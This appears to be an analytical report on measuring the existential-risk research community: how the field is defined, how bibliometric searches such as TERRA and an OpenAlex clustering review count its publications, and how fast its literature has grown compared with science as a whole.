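# The Size, Growth and Composition of the Existential-Risk Research Community

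## What is the existential-risk research community, and why is it hard to count?

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and of ways to prevent them. Its usual subjects are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers, climate scientists, biologists, computer scientists and policy analysts work on it in universities, think tanks, charities and companies. No professional register lists them, so anyone counting them has to decide what the field's terms mean and then whom to include.

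### The two definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss; a genocide is local and terminal; the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An outcome that people survive still counts if they can never recover from it. Bostrom did not count a conventional world war, which he classed as endurable, or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because neither would permanently ruin humanity's potential.

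A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious harm to a large share of humanity, and existential risks are the most extreme cases. The term became prominent through *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays edited by Bostrom and Ćirković (2008). The Future of Humanity Institute's web page for the book gives a rough threshold. A disaster with 10,000 deaths is too small, one with 10 million is large enough, and the editors saw no need for an exact cut-off in between.

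*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, describes how later writers raised the threshold for a global catastrophe. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set it at a tenth of the world's population, and in 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a quarter, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The choice of definition affects who counts as part of the field. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at most about 100 million people, or 5.4% of humanity, so a historian of that pandemic studies a global catastrophe by the 2008 threshold but not by the 2016 one.

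The meaning of "existential" is also unsettled. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions based on lost potential or lost expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom's later work ties the idea to technological maturity. On that reading, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, which they think few people would accept. For counting, this dispute probably matters less than deciding which work falls within the field, since the main literature searches look for both terms.

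### How a field formed around the terms

Scientists worried about the end of humanity long before the subject had a name. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. But Beard and Torres (2024), in their history *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated the separate dangers as one class. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which has since closed. The 2008 volume gathered 25 experts, and the institute held a conference on the subject the month it was published. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2011 or 2012 (accounts differ) and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Much of the money for this growth came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to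 do the most good. More recently the field has drawn in people from disaster studies, the earth sciences and public policy, many of whom do not share the founders' ethical views.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

A count of the community by vocabulary includes anyone who uses the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in their work. A count by employer includes anyone who works at an organisation devoted to the subject. A count by contribution includes anyone whose work lowers such a risk, whatever they call it. The results can differ widely, as the cases of three people show.

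| | By vocabulary | By employer | By contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-winter modeller in a university science department | Usually out | Out | In, if measuring a danger helps to lower it |
| Interpretability engineer at an AI company | Usually out | Out, unless a safety team counts as an organisation | In, if advanced AI is such a risk and the work makes it safer |
| Philosopher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | In | In | Arguable |

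The modeller studies what happens when smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight for years. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses climate simulations to estimate skin-cancer deaths after a regional and a global nuclear war. The researchers work mostly in environmental, atmospheric and medical research, and the paper's title, abstract and introduction contain neither of the field's terms. A search for those terms in titles and abstracts would miss these researchers, and so would a list of staff at existential-risk institutes.

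Yet there is a case for counting the modeller, because the field relies heavily on research of this kind. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, uses outside climate teams' estimates that over 2 billion people would die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, the closing chapter of a book from the Cambridge centre, argues for engaging with researchers whose work helps to reduce global risks, even though they may have no personal commitment to that goal.

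Xu and colleagues find up to 75,000 extra skin-cancer deaths in the century after the regional war, but fewer than normal after the global one, because so much soot would shade the ground. Harm on that scale is far short of a global catastrophe, though it matters as part of a much larger disaster. Climate teams also disagree, and some expect far less soot and milder effects. A team that finds a smaller danger has done useful work, but it would be hard to argue that this lowered the risk. Anyone who counts researchers by contribution therefore has to decide whether estimating the harm is enough. It seems reasonable to say yes, since governments can't easily prepare for damage that nobody has estimated, but others could judge differently.

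An interpretability engineer tries to work out how a neural network produces an answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) collects early results from one such team, including minor points that the team is "unlikely to ever write a paper about". An engineer could do this work for years without writing the phrase "existential risk". The engineer's employer develops and sells AI systems, so a count by employer leaves the engineer out unless the counter treats company safety teams as separate organisations and decides which of them qualify. A count by contribution includes the engineer only if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and seeing inside the systems helps to prevent it, and both claims are contested. The same knowledge may also help the company to build more capable products.

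The philosopher seems easy to count by employer or by vocabulary, because the Cambridge centre exists to study and reduce risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and its staff use the field's terms all the time. But a count by employer could miss a colleague who writes on the same questions at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Both centres are among the three in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Contribution is harder to establish for the philosopher than for either of the others. An article on how to define existential catastrophe may sharpen other people's thinking, but it would be hard to name a risk that it has lowered. A strict count by contribution could therefore leave out a philosopher who has spent a career in the field and include a climate modeller who has never heard of it.

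Vocabulary and employer are reasonable tests for counting a community, meaning people who see themselves as working on a shared subject. Contribution is the better test for measuring how much effort goes into protecting humanity, but it is hard to decide whom to exclude. Vaccine developers, astronomers who track asteroids and arms-control diplomats could all be counted. Two estimates that differ tenfold could both be right if one measures the community and the other measures the effort.

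### Why each boundary is hard to apply

Sundaram and Mani, who both work at the Cambridge centre, list practical obstacles to counting the community, one of which is that the terms are recent. A search for "existential risk" will find little from before 2002, although research on nuclear winter goes back to the early 1980s and scientists' warnings about nuclear weapons to the 1940s. Part of any rise in the number of papers that use the phrase therefore comes from people adopting a new label for work that they or others were already doing.

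People also use "existential risk" loosely. An article may discuss the "existential risks" to a particular industry. Sundaram and Mani add that a search for risks to humanity as a whole brings in a vast religious literature on the apocalypse. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) is a statistical review of publications that use either "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". The team found papers in which the existential risk was a patient's illness, and had to remove whole groups of irrelevant documents. "Global catastrophic risk" causes less trouble because hardly anyone outside the field uses it.

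Searches also miss relevant work that does not use the terms. This is a bigger problem than finding a stray paper about an industry, which a counter can discard. Jehn and colleagues state that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the literature that names them. They also found that nuclear war did not form its own research cluster in their data, even though scientists have studied it for about as long as they have studied human-caused climate change. This would be expected if most nuclear-winter modellers write as Xu and colleagues do. The alternative is to judge each paper by its relevance, as the volunteers behind TERRA, a Cambridge bibliography of the field, do with help from a machine-learning classifier. That brings in some of the missing work but makes the count depend on the volunteers' opinions.

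Counting by employer is difficult because very few institutions carry either term in their names. Some of the research takes place at think tanks and centres whose stated theme is the collapse of civilisations or the long-term future. Other organisations treat it as one interest among many. Sundaram and Mani's list, for example, includes the World Economic Forum, most of whose staff would not count as existential-risk researchers. Publication records don't help much either. Jehn and colleagues note that their data source mostly gives an author's university but not the department or centre, so the philosopher at the Cambridge centre appears simply as someone at Cambridge.

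The field is also hard to count because of where its work is published. Researchers who measure a field normally start from a bibliographic database, a searchable index of scholarly publications such as Scopus, Web of Science or OpenAlex. These databases cover journals and academic books well, but they cover grey literature (reports, forum posts and working documents published outside journals and academic presses) much less well. Sundaram and Mani believe that much of the field's output is grey literature, some of it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and some circulated informally in Google Documents. They call this evidence anecdotal, and better evidence would be hard to get because nobody can index private documents. Few if any journals are dedicated to the subject, so researchers also can't measure the field by counting the papers in its two or three main journals.

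### Publications, labour and money

Publications are the easiest of the three usual quantities to check. Each one has a date, named authors and a list of references, so a count can show how the literature has grown and which topics it covers, and another researcher can repeat the search. But a two-page comment and a book each count as one item, and some work never becomes a publication. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* reports that the Cambridge centre launched an online textbook and course on nuclear weapons in May 2026, and a count of papers misses the work of teaching such a course. The number of papers is also a poor guide to influence, and Jehn and colleagues call it an imperfect measure of an author's importance to the field.

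Labour is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one person employed full time, so ten professors who each spend a tenth of their time on the subject count as one FTE, although a headcount would list all ten. The measure can include people who rarely publish, such as interpretability engineers or the staff of a policy charity. But hardly anyone records how they divide their time, so estimates usually start with a list of organisations and rely on guesses about how many people in each do relevant work and for how much of the week. FTEs also don't measure how productive that work is.

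Funding shows what donors and governments are willing to pay for, and some funders publish their grants. Company budgets are harder to see, and a grant announced in one year may pay for work over the next three or four. Funders' labels don't always describe the work accurately. Cremer and Kemp added up grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy and warned that not everything under its heading of risks from AI concerned existential risk. Spending also depends on prices, so an experiment on a large AI model can cost far more than a year of philosophy without involving more people.

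Combining these figures, for example by dividing spending by FTEs to get the cost of a researcher, or papers by FTEs to get a rate of output, can mislead because each quantity tends to have its own boundary. Counts of papers mostly go by vocabulary, counts of labour by employer, and counts of money by what the funder thinks the work will achieve. The nuclear-winter modeller's grant could therefore be included in the spending while the modeller's papers and hours are missing from the other counts. Dividing the figures would then make the field look expensive and unproductive only because the counts cover different work.

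## How are publications on existential risk found and counted?

Researchers count publications on existential risk by searching a database for candidates and then deciding which are about the subject. Two teams have done this carefully. The Cambridge group behind TERRA asked volunteers to read abstracts one at a time and trained a classifier on their answers. Jehn and colleagues grouped documents by the works they cite and judged whole groups at once. Their totals, together with some from simpler database searches, range from 76 to 12,635, mostly because of different choices about where to search and what to include.

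### How TERRA searches for candidates

Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*, describe how they built TERRA. The chapter reprints a 2020 article, and its figures date from August 2018. The team began with an older reading list, the Global Challenges Bibliography, which covers work up to 2013. They searched Scopus using its keywords and checked which listed items the search missed. If Scopus held a missed item, they added a keyword that would find it, unless every possible keyword was too general.

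In the final search, the team looked for 29 terms in titles, abstracts and keywords. The terms include technical phrases such as "existential catastrophe" and "infinite risk", and everyday words such as "doom" and "apocalypse". The team also searched reference lists for eight of the more specific terms, so the search can return a paper that never mentions human extinction but cites a work with that phrase in its title. By 31 August 2018 the team's database held 12,635 publications. The team used only Scopus because it was the only database their software could search automatically each month.

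Volunteers then apply a written rule. A risk is catastrophic if it would cause roughly 10 million deaths or more, in line with the 2008 volume, and existential if it would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. A paper doesn't have to use either term, but it must deal explicitly with the possibility, probability, impact or management of such a risk. For example, an estimate of the chance that an asteroid kills everyone qualifies, but a study of the geological traces of a past impact does not. Papers on climate change qualify only if they concern a global catastrophe. The rule also excludes works about art, fiction or religion, which should remove many of the results for a search term like "apocalypse".

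TERRA selects papers by relevance, but only from those that a keyword search has already returned. Its guidance for volunteers gives the probability or impact of nuclear winter as an example of a subject to include, but "nuclear winter" is not one of the search terms. A volunteer will see a paper on nuclear winter only if its abstract uses one of the 29 terms or its reference list contains one of the eight.

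Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which runs TERRA, says on the project's methods page that this was partly deliberate. The literature on a single risk such as climate change is too large to catalogue, and a general bibliography makes it easier to compare risks. CSER planned to add separate searches for each risk later.

### What the volunteers decided

Anyone could assess publications. The team advertised on social media and at a Cambridge conference, and offered co-authorship to people who assessed at least 500. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed at least one publication, and 19 had reached 500. Eight of those 19 worked at CSER.

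The volunteers had assessed 10,001 publications, or 79% of the database, and 2,313 of these (23%) were judged relevant by at least one volunteer. Two or more volunteers had assessed 5,961 of the publications, but only 628 of those (11%) were judged relevant by at least two.

Shackelford and colleagues also calculated how far readers agreed. A paper scores 100% if all its readers give the same answer and 50% if they split evenly. The average over the 5,961 papers was 87%, but that includes 4,239 papers that the readers unanimously rejected, each of which scores 100%. The average for the other 1,722, which at least one person had called relevant, was only 56%. The volunteers agreed much less about which papers belonged than about which plainly didn't.

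Agreement varied somewhat by subject and was highest, at 74%, for papers on biotechnology. The team asked people to include a paper when they were unsure, which probably lowered agreement. CSER later wrote that participants could be too permissive, especially at first, and that the database probably contains more false positives than it would like. Its staff have since clarified the criteria and removed some papers by hand.

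The counts of 2,313 and 628 cover only the publications that volunteers had assessed. Applying the two rates to all 12,635 publications in the database gives about 2,900 relevant papers if one vote is enough and about 1,300 if a paper needs two. The lower figure is especially rough because the papers with several readers were not a random sample. A monthly email had pointed volunteers towards recent papers that the classifier had picked out. The true number is probably between the two estimates. Volunteers were told to be generous, so one vote is weak evidence that a paper belongs, but the two-vote rule excludes a paper with only two readers if either has doubts. CSER's downloadable bibliography uses the one-vote rule.

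### Precision and recall in TERRA's classifier

New papers appear every month, so the team trained a neural network to predict the volunteers' judgements. They trained it on a random 80% of the papers that people had already assessed and tested it on the other 20%. The network takes the first 200 words of an abstract, converts each word into a list of numbers that captures how it relates to the other words, and calculates a probability that the paper is relevant.

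Someone still has to choose how high that probability must be before a paper goes on the list. A low threshold gives high recall, meaning that the list contains most of the relevant papers, but low precision, meaning that much of the list is irrelevant. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. The team tried three thresholds on the 2,758 publications that nobody had assessed by 28 August 2018.

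| Setting | Papers selected | Precision | Estimated relevant papers selected | Share of relevant papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 1,258 | 24% | 305 | 4% |
| Medium recall | 696 | 33% | 233 | 25% |
| Low recall | 243 | 50% | 122 | 50% |

At the high-recall setting, volunteers would read 1,258 abstracts instead of 2,758. About 24% of those 1,258, or 305 papers, would be relevant, and the volunteers would miss very few relevant papers. The low-recall setting cuts the reading to 243 abstracts but misses half of the relevant papers. That may be fine for a monthly email of suggested reading, but it would be a poor basis for a count.

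In principle, multiplying the number of papers selected by the precision and dividing by the recall corrects for both kinds of error. For the three settings, this gives about 318, 309 and 244 relevant papers. These estimates should match, because all three are of the number of relevant papers among the same 2,758. The precision and recall figures come from the test papers and evidently don't apply exactly to the unread ones.

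As a different check, Shackelford and colleagues applied the share of papers that at least two readers had called relevant, 11%, to the 2,758 and got 303, very close to 305. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 23% rate for a single vote would have given about 640. The volunteers' opinions are the only standard of relevance available, so their disagreement limits how accurate any classifier can be shown to be.

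A paper enters TERRA's main bibliography only after at least one person has assessed it, so the classifier's errors don't enter directly. The project's home page, CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, lists the monthly predictions separately, going back to June 2019.

CSER has also considered newer language models and saw some evidence that they could improve precision and recall together, but thought it might be too soon to adopt them. Today's models could surely read 12,635 abstracts faster and more consistently than 51 volunteers, but someone would still have to decide what counts as relevant, the part the volunteers found hard.

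A more serious limit is that the 96% recall applies only to papers that the Scopus search had already returned, so it doesn't account for those the keywords missed. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that they missed a good deal. Jehn, the OpenAlex review's lead author, used TERRA's list for a forum post ranking 25 researchers by number of papers published. One reader asked why Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy, was absent. Jehn found that TERRA held only one of Whittlestone's papers, apparently because the keywords hadn't caught the rest. The same reader thought Bostrom's total of 15 was too low. Jehn agreed that the database would undercount some people, but added that several of Bostrom's papers weren't directly about existential risk.

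Another commenter argued that counts like these mostly reflect how people format and tag research, so almost nothing can be concluded from them. Jehn replied that because many people had classified the papers, the result is a good proxy for what researchers think belongs to their field. That seems a fair defence of TERRA as a picture of the field's academic core, but it doesn't cover authors whose papers the volunteers never saw.

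### How Jehn and colleagues sort documents by their references

Jehn and colleagues used fewer search terms than TERRA but looked for them in more of each document. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open-access database, for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts. The search returned 3,437 documents. A full-text search can find a paper that uses a term only once. Such a paper might be important to the field or might only mention existential risk in passing, so the team needed a way to sort the results.

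They used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite many of the same works. They assumed that authors who draw on the same literature are probably taking part in the same discussion. Famous works would distort this measure because so many papers cite them, so the team divided the weight of each shared reference by the number of times that documents in the dataset cite it. Suppose two papers share two references. One is a classic that 200 documents cite, and it adds 1/200 to the strength of the link between the papers. The other is an obscure report that only these two cite, and it adds 1/2, a hundred times as much.

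A document's total link strength is the sum of its links to all the others. VOSviewer, a widely used program, grouped strongly linked documents into clusters. The team discarded documents that shared no references with the main group, those with a total link strength below two, and clusters of five documents or fewer.

Each member of the review team read titles and abstracts from the clusters and independently wrote a short description of each cluster. The team removed eight clusters that most members considered irrelevant and, after a closer reading, three more that contained very few relevant documents. They based the main review on the remaining 1,105 documents, just under a third of the original 3,437.

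The requirement to share references removed the most documents. Roughly half of the documents, or about 1,700, had no connection to the main group, so the other cuts together must have removed something like 600. Some of the unconnected documents were irrelevant, but OpenAlex's reference lists can also be wrong or missing, and a document without a reference list can't be coupled to any other.

The team checked the unconnected documents by hand and found many important works. Many were books or general works on the field, including *The Era of Global Risk*, a collection of introductory texts edited by Beard and others. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* was also among them, although Kemp co-wrote the review. The review discusses these works separately, so its figure of 1,105 for the size of the literature excludes some of the field's best-known books and one of its best-known critiques.

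The figure also includes some papers that don't belong. The team kept or removed most clusters as a whole, so irrelevant papers stayed in if most of their cluster was relevant. In the cluster on pandemics, for example, most studies use "existential risk" only as a general description of how dangerous a pandemic is. Irrelevant papers raise the total and the missing books lower it, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

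An anonymous referee of Jehn and colleagues' paper noted in the journal's open review that another team would probably not arrive at a count of exactly 1,105, because so much depended on the researchers' own judgement in interpreting articles and clusters. The referee still found the methods solid and as explicit as they could be. Jehn and colleagues have published their code and data, so others can at least see where they would have decided differently.

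### Why the totals differ so much

Sundaram and Mani used a simpler method, which they call crude. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for each of the field's two terms and counted the English-language academic results up to 2024, without sorting them. The table shows their figures beside the others.

| Total | Source | Database and date | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,635 | Shackelford and colleagues | Scopus, August 2018 | Any of 29 terms in the title, abstract or keywords, or any of eight in the references |
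| 2,313 | Shackelford and colleagues | 10,001 of those publications | At least one volunteer called it relevant |
| 628 | Shackelford and colleagues | 5,961 with two or more readers | At least two volunteers called it relevant |
| 3,437 | Jehn and colleagues | OpenAlex, July 2024 | Either of the field's terms in the title, abstract or available full text |
| 1,105 | Jehn and colleagues | The same search | Linked to the main group by references, in a cluster that the team kept |
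| 455 | Sundaram and Mani | Scopus, up to 2024 | "Existential risk" |
| 131 | Sundaram and Mani | Scopus, up to 2024 | "Global catastrophic risk" |
| 244 | Sundaram and Mani | Web of Science, up to 2024 | "Existential risk" |
| 76 | Sundaram and Mani | Web of Science, up to 2024 | "Global catastrophic risk" |

The effect of the search terms is clearest within Scopus. Some papers use both of the field's terms, so the number that use at least one is between 455 and 586. Several years earlier, TERRA's search of the same database returned more than 20 times as many publications. Most were irrelevant, but even the 2,313 that a volunteer accepted are about four times the upper end of the later range. This suggests that searching for the two terms alone misses much of the work that people in the field would consider part of it, though some of the difference must arise because TERRA's volunteers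 judged relevance generously.

The count also depends on the database. A search for "existential risk" returns 455 results in Scopus and 244 in Web of Science. OpenAlex returns about six times as many documents as Scopus for the two terms together, or more if many papers use both. Jehn and colleagues consider OpenAlex similar in scope to the commercial databases, so the difference is probably mainly because they also searched full texts, while a normal Scopus search covers only titles, abstracts and keywords.

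Coverage varies between databases and changes over time. In November 2026 the German bibliometrics network KB (2026) launched a dashboard that tracks differences between OpenAlex and Scopus, and between successive versions of the databases. An exact repeat of the July 2024 search, with the same cut-off date, might give a different total today.

TERRA's 628 papers with two votes are close in number to the 455 to 586 papers in Scopus that use the field's terms, but the two lists aren't necessarily similar. TERRA's figure stops in 2018, covers less than half of its database and includes papers that use neither term. The best single figure for academic work that both uses the field's vocabulary and draws on its literature is probably 1,105, though that count is missing books. TERRA's results suggest that Scopus contained between 1,300 and 2,900 relevant papers by 2018, whatever their vocabulary,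 and the number must be higher now.

### What all the searches miss

Searches miss some papers only because the database has no access to their full text. Several studies of who might be able or willing to cause a global catastrophe discuss the field's central concepts but don't name them in the title or abstract. Jehn and colleagues think this is why their search missed such work by Torres and by Kallenborn and Ackerman. A full-text search therefore favours open-access papers over paywalled ones. The searches may also miss work in other languages, since all the search terms in these projects are English.

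The larger gap is relevant work that doesn't use the terms, including some of the team's own research. Jehn also led a study of whether seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, but the review leaves it out because the study mentions neither existential nor global catastrophic risk. The team thinks this may be common in technical research, where authors see no need to restate the broad motive for their work in every paper. Their other examples are a University of Helsinki group that studies worldwide food shocks and the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which explicitly discusses human extinction.

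Researchers could add search terms such as "nuclear winter" or "food shock", and Jehn and colleagues published a list of keywords for each cluster to help others do so. But each new term brings in more irrelevant papers. TERRA's volunteers, for example, judged at least 77% of what they read to be irrelevant. A broad enough search would also end up measuring climate science or epidemiology instead of the existential-risk research community.

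Databases also miss many books and much grey literature. Scopus focuses on journal articles and omits many books on existential risk, including *Our Final Century* by the astronomer Martin Rees. OpenAlex generally doesn't include newspaper articles and blogs, because they lack the digital identifiers that publishers assign to papers. For this reason it is missing a BBC article by Kemp on the people and organisations that could cause a catastrophe, and much of what researchers post on the Effective Altruism Forum and the AI Alignment Forum, a similar site for technical work on AI safety. One commenter on Jehn's author ranking objected that it left out Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher whose contributions the commenter rated above those of many people on the list. Jehn accepted that much of Cotra's work is outside academic publishing and therefore not in TERRA.

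In 2022 Kirchner and colleagues gathered research from a variety of sources on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Jehn and colleagues, they found that only a small fraction of it had appeared in traditional academic outlets, so a count confined to journals would have missed most of the research they collected. AI research has changed so much since then that the share could be quite different today. The study also didn't measure the share for nuclear war, pandemics or the rest of the field, where Jehn and colleagues think the same pattern could plausibly hold, but probably less strongly.

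## How fast has the literature grown?

Jehn and colleagues counted about 10 publications from 2010 that use the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and more than 150 from 2023, an increase of about 23% a year. Scientific publishing as a whole grew by about 4% a year over the same period. TERRA's older series, which counts publications by their relevance rather than the terms they use, shows much slower growth, so part of the rise probably comes from researchers adopting the field's terms.

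### From 10 documents to 150

The yearly figures cover only documents in the clusters that Jehn and colleagues kept. They rose from 10 to 150 over 13 years, a fifteenfold increase. This is equivalent to constant growth of about 23% a year (15^(1/13) − 1), or doubling every 3.3 years.

The result depends a good deal on the starting figure, which Jehn and colleagues give only as "around" 10. A count that small can easily change by three or four from one year to the next because a special issue appears or a few authors finish early. The table shows the results for other starting figures.

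| Documents in 2010 | Documents in 2023 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 7 | 150 | 27% | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 150 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 13 | 150 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| 20 | 150 | 17% | 4.5 years |
| 10 | 170 | 24% | 3.2 years |

Ten more documents in 2010 would lower the growth rate by six percentage points, while 20 more in 2023 would raise it by only one. The irrelevant papers that remain in the data change the rate only if their share of the total has changed.

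Growth was probably not steady either. If the yearly number of documents had risen by a constant 23%, the total for 2010 to 2023 would be about 750. The team kept 1,105 documents in all. Subtracting 100 for the years before 2010 and 90 for the first half of 2024 leaves more than 900, assuming that the yearly figures cover the same documents. The middle years must therefore have produced more documents than constant growth implies, which suggests that growth was faster than average in the early 2010s and slower later.

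### Compared with all of science

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) counts research articles and conference papers in Scopus after removing journals suspected of poor practice. According to its *Technical Appendix* (2026), the world total rose from 1.92 million in 2010 to 3.28 million in 2023. That is an increase of 71%, or 4.2% a year, a rate that doubles output in about 17 years.

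Other ways of counting give somewhat faster growth. *The strain on scientific publishing* reports that the number of articles indexed in Scopus and Web of Science grew by about 47% from 2016 to 2022, or 6.6% a year, compared with 38% over the same period in NCSES's figures. Even the slowest growth in the table above, 17% a year, is much faster than both.

Dividing Jehn and colleagues' figures by NCSES's gives about 5 documents per million scientific papers in 2010 and 46 per million in 2023, roughly a ninefold rise. Both levels are rough, because OpenAlex includes books and NCSES's 14 fields leave out philosophy, which includes much of the early work on existential risk. The ninefold rise is more reliable, provided that neither database changed its coverage much, but it started from a very low base. The field's yearly output grew by about 140 documents between 2010 and 2023, compared with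 1.36 million for science as a whole.

### TERRA's earlier series

Shackelford and colleagues plotted the results of TERRA's Scopus search by year from 1978 to 2017, with one line for everything the search returned and another for the papers that at least one volunteer had called relevant. They describe the growth in search results as exponential, but the trend lines they print are quadratic. For all results the equation is

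y = 0.393332x² − 1555.64x + 1538163

where x is the calendar year and y the number of publications. This is roughly the same as 12 + 0.39 × (x − 1977.5)², so the curve starts at about 12 publications in 1978 and reaches about 625 in 2017.

An exponential curve rises by the same percentage every year. In a quadratic curve like this one, each year's increase is larger than the last by a fixed amount, here about 0.8 of a publication, and the percentage growth eventually falls, from about 8% a year in 2000 to 5% in 2017. The authors may have meant "exponential" in the everyday sense of "faster and faster", but the two kinds of curve give very different projections.

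The line for relevant papers is flatter. Its equation gives about 100 papers in 2010 and 130 in 2017, though rounding in the printed coefficients could move both figures up or down by about 20. This is roughly 4% growth a year, barely more than the 3.4% that NCSES's totals show for all of science over those seven years. Shackelford and colleagues also found that relevant papers were a falling share of the search results.

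Even 4% may be too high. Shackelford and colleagues report that the number of publications seemed to rise rapidly after 2000 and then fall rapidly after 2010. They call the drop surprising and don't explain it. Their quadratic curves can't show it, because they only rise after their lowest point. Indexing delays could have lowered the counts for the last year or two, but they can't account for a decline that began in 2010, and NCSES's count of Scopus papers rose every year during that time.

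This is hard to reconcile with Jehn and colleagues' remark that TERRA's data mirror their own trend. From 2010 to 2017, when the two published series overlap, one rises steeply while the other rises slowly or falls. Jehn and colleagues may have used a later version of TERRA's bibliography, which CSER keeps updating, and growth could have picked up after 2017.

Both series could still be right, because they measure different things. TERRA's trend line shows about ten times as many relevant papers for 2010 as Jehn and colleagues found, since TERRA accepts papers that use neither of the field's terms. If researchers wrote about 100 relevant papers every year, but the number using the terms rose from 10 to 40, a count based on the terms would quadruple even though the number of relevant papers hadn't changed. Something like this may well have happened, since at a steady 23% a year, Jehn and colleagues'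 series would have reached about 43 documents in 2017, or a third of the figure on TERRA's curve, up from a tenth in 2010. These fractions are only illustrative because the series come from different databases.

Someone could test this by checking what share of TERRA's relevant papers used either term in each year. If the share rose steeply, much of the 23% would reflect a change of label. Until someone checks, the figure is best read as growth in work labelled as existential-risk research, and research on the dangers themselves may have grown much more slowly.

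### The dip in 2020

Jehn and colleagues counted fewer new documents in 2020 than in 2019, although NCSES's total for all of science rose by 6% that year. They suggest that COVID-19 caused the drop. The number of new documents fell or stayed level in every cluster except the one on pandemics, where it rose. They infer that researchers studying other catastrophes turned to the pandemic, and that some of them worked on it outside academia, which would explain why the total fell. They also cite a 2022 study by Riccaboni and Verginer, who found a similar pattern in the life sciences, where papers on COVID-19 surged and those on everything else declined.

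The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Most papers in the pandemic cluster use "existential risk" only loosely, so many of their authors may never have worked on other catastrophes. If so, the cluster's growth isn't evidence that anyone switched subjects. The timing also doesn't quite fit. Journals often take many months to review and publish a paper, so many papers dated 2020 were probably finished before the pandemic, and a change of subject that spring should have affected the 2021 figures more.

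A change in OpenAlex's coverage could also have produced a dip. The number of search results depends heavily on how many full texts the database can search. When OpenAlex added full-text search for 57 million articles, many keyword searches returned about 30 times as many results. That text came from the General Index, a database of short phrases extracted from journal articles. But Portenoy (2023) wrote in *New Features* that coverage from this source "cuts off abruptly" for works published in 2020 or later. To fill the gap, OpenAlex began indexing the text of open-access PDFs.

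Jehn and colleagues ran their search in July 2024, after that repair, but the search could still miss a paywalled paper from 2020 that mentions existential risk only in its body. It might find a similar paper from 2019 through the General Index. A lasting loss would lower the count for every year from 2020 onwards, which in a fast-growing series could look like a single bad year followed by renewed growth. It might also help explain why the pandemic cluster was the exception, since publishers made many COVID-19 papers free to read.

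This is conjecture, and Jehn and colleagues don't consider it when they discuss the dip. If it is right, the later totals are too low relative to the earlier ones, and the true growth rate is somewhat above 23%. OpenAlex's documentation page *Get N-grams* also suggests that later papers are undercounted, since it notes that older and highly cited works are more likely to have phrases in the index. The PDFs have the opposite effect, because they improved coverage most for recent papers. It's hard to say which effect is larger without a fresh count.

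TERRA provides a small check, because its search doesn't use full texts. CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* lists how many recent papers the classifier picked out for each monthly update. The July to December updates contain 42 papers in 2019 and 35 in 2020. This fall is weak support for a real dip, since chance could easily account for a difference of seven papers. The updates also include only selected papers, and the list has no updates for August or October 2019.

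A better test would be to repeat Jehn and colleagues' count using only titles and abstracts. If the dip disappeared, full-text coverage would be the likely cause. If it remained, the next step would be to check whether individual authors who wrote about AI or nuclear war in 2018 and 2019 wrote about COVID-19 in the next two years and less about their old subjects.

### Growth since 2023 and the effect of AI

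The last full year in Jehn and colleagues' data is 2023, and CSER's project page for TERRA gives no yearly totals. A raw count for later years would be easy to make, since OpenAlex lets users group works by publication year. But it wouldn't be comparable with the earlier series unless someone also repeated the clustering and removed the irrelevant groups.

There would be about 280 documents in 2026 if growth continued at 23% a year, or about 170 if the literature has only kept pace with the long-run growth of science. NCSES's *Discovery* (2026) puts the world's output at 3.53 million papers in 2024, 7% more than in 2023, after a rise of only 1.5% the year before. If papers on existential risk increased by only a few per cent in 2024, the field's share of the world's papers would therefore have fallen.

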